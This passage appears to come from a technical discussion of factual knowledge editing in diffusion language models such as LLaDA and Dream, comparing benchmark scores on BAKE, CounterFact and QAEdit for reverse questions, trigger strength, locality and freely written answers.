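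LLaDA's 63.24% isn't comparable with BAKE's scores for autoregressive models, because BAKE's filter makes those scores start from zero, while LLaDA started at 22.35%. LLaDA's gain of about 41 points is a fairer comparison, though it still comes from a different set of edits.

### What the judgment scores add

The forward edit raised judgment scores by 8 points in LLaDA and 14 in Dream, but scores on open questions didn't improve. This fits the explanation that a judgment question triggers the forward edit by naming Paris. It is better evidence than BAKE's comparison between editing methods, because here the same edit to the same model helps with one kind of question and not the other. A general shift towards "yes" could still account for some of the rise.

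The unedited scores also cast doubt on BAKE's starting point of zero for judgments, because its filter checks only the open question. A model can rank London above Paris and still answer "yes" when asked whether Paris is the capital of England, as the unedited LLaDA did for nearly a third of the edits. Some of the "yes" answers credited to ROME and other methods may therefore predate the edits. However, LLaMA-2 7B's judgment scores were low after fine-tuning and MEND, so its starting score was probably lower than LLaDA's, unless those two methods reduced it.

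### Measured trigger strengths

The preprint also measures the trigger strength α(k), the fraction of an installed edit that a query activates. The team used 1,000 BAKE edits to LLaDA and took the highest value at any position in each query:

| Edit | Paraphrase | Reverse question |
|---|---|---|
| Forward key only | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Forward and reverse keys | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Both, with all views | 0.62 | 0.61 |

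For CounterFact prompts about neighbouring subjects, α was 0.03, with or without the additional views.

The 0.08 fits what ROME's formula implies, that an edit keyed to Paris should have little effect on a question about England. The edit with only the forward key also barely changed the balance between the old and new answers to reverse questions. But these measurements come from a diffusion model, so they don't replace the same test on an autoregressive one.

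The full set of views raised α on reverse questions only from 0.56 to 0.61, but the share of correct answers rose from 42% to 63%. Better coverage of the possible keys is unlikely to explain all of that increase. A better value is a more likely cause, because the search required the value to work in many different views. On paraphrases, the same change barely moved α but more than doubled the edit's effect on the answer.

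Combined keys might also reduce leaks between facts about one entity, such as the edit to Marco Reus's citizenship that changed answers about his wife. If the key at "Reus" includes the relation, the two questions produce different keys. But some views hide most of the relation, which should move the average key closer to the key for the name alone. The locality tests cover other subjects and unrelated text, so they can't show which effect is larger.

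### When the model has to write the answer

The scoring rule used here only requires "Paris" to be more probable than "London", which is easier than writing the answer. The team tested written answers on 2,272 facts from QAEdit, a benchmark with freely written answers, that each model had answered wrongly before the edit. After Multi-View Edit, LLaDA's answers to the original prompts were fully right 17.6% of the time and at least partly right 32.5% of the time. Dream scored 23.8% and 44.6%. On reworded questions, the shares at least partly right fell to 25.5% for LLaDA and 39.3% for Dream.

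Park and Jo identify one cause, a mismatch between how the edit is optimised and how the model writes its answer. Suppose an edit moves Lionel Messi to "Inter Miami". The search for the value starts with both words hidden and scores them together, but the model may fill in "Inter" first when it answers. It then has to complete "Inter ___", and the search never optimised the edit for that state. An autoregressive edit avoids this mismatch because its search scores each word of the answer given the words before it. The problem rarely shows up on CounterFact, because about 98% of the dataset's new objects are a single token for LLaDA.

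Their correction includes partly filled answers in the search. Multi-View Edit reports that adding such answers to its own method raised the share of LLaDA's answers that were at least partly right from 32.5% to 51.1% on the original prompts, and from 25.5% to 43.7% on reworded questions. The two methods evidently address different faults, one in how a question reaches the edit and the other in how the model writes out the result. But most answers to reworded questions were still completely wrong.

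Multi-View Edit also requires labels for the subject, relation and object. BAKE and CounterFact provide them, but a user's sentence might contain several facts or have a relation split across it. The QAEdit results cover only forward questions, so they don't show whether an edited model could write "Paris" when asked for the capital of England. Adding partly filled names to the reverse views and having the model write its answers would test this.
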